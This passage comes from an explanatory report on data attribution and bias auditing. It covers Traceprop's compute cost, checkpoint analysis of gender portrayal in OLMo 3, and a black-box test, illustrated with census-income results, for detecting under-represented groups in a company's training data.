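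Attribution is coming to require less computation. In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal (2026) recorded the necessary gradients while adapting a language model with a billion parameters, which added only 2.6% to the training time. But the resulting scores aren't necessarily useful. In a test on a smaller language model, differences between attribution methods were indistinguishable from random noise. Attribution was also no better at finding mislabelled examples than simpler measures, such as the size of an example's gradient.

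Developers who keep copies of a model from each stage of training can look for the stage at which a problem arose instead of the documents responsible. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia and Hoyle (2026) did this with OLMo 3, a model family whose developers publish such copies. They asked each copy to write stories about people with given jobs and education. When the prompt didn't state a gender, each stage of training after pretraining made the model more likely to write about a woman. This result concerns portrayal rather than error and doesn't identify any document, but developers can use it to decide which data to examine first.

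### What outsiders can infer

An outsider without the training data can't compute any of these rankings, but can sometimes infer from a model's answers that its data contained too few members of a group. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) presents a test for this, based on models' tendency to be more accurate on cases close to their training examples.

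The auditor trains a reference model on balanced data, using the same learning method as the company and about as many examples. The auditor then uses a simple classifier to tell this model apart from the company's by their accuracy on batches of cases. If the classifier succeeds much more often on men's cases than on women's, the company's data may have contained too few women. To find out how large a difference can arise by chance, the auditor repeats the procedure with pairs of reference models.

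Comparing the company's accuracy on men and women directly would be simpler, but it can be misleading, as a test with models that predicted income from California census data showed. The table compares the two approaches using AUC, and the last column shows how often the new test detected the imbalance at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Men in the training data | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | AUC, direct comparison | AUC, new test | Detected by new test |
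|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.0% | 78.7% | 0.61 | 0.99 | 98% |
| 90% | 78.5% | 79.8% | 0.11 | 0.90 | 80% |
| 80% | 77.5% | 80.3% | 0.00 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 60% | 75.9% | 80.2% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 15% |

Women's incomes were easier to predict, so a model trained only on data from men was almost equally accurate for both sexes, and comparing the two accuracies would have shown little sign of a problem. The new test detected that the model did worse on women, relative to men, than a model trained on balanced data would.

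Across the tasks in which one group was entirely missing, the new test's AUC ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. The direct comparison did better for a model trained only on white faces, with an AUC of almost 1.00 compared with 0.80 for the new test. With a 60–40 split, the new test did no better than guessing.

Even a positive result needs careful interpretation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies trained their income models on data that were 90% male, and the rest used balanced data. The test would detect about 80 of the 100, but it would also flag about 90 of the other 900, so more than half of the flagged companies would have used balanced data. Juarez and colleagues add that under-representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for unequal accuracy.

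The auditor also needs their own representative data and enough information about the company's methods to build a comparable model. Journalists might manage this for a program that predicts incomes, but few organisations could afford to train a reference model for a leading chatbot.
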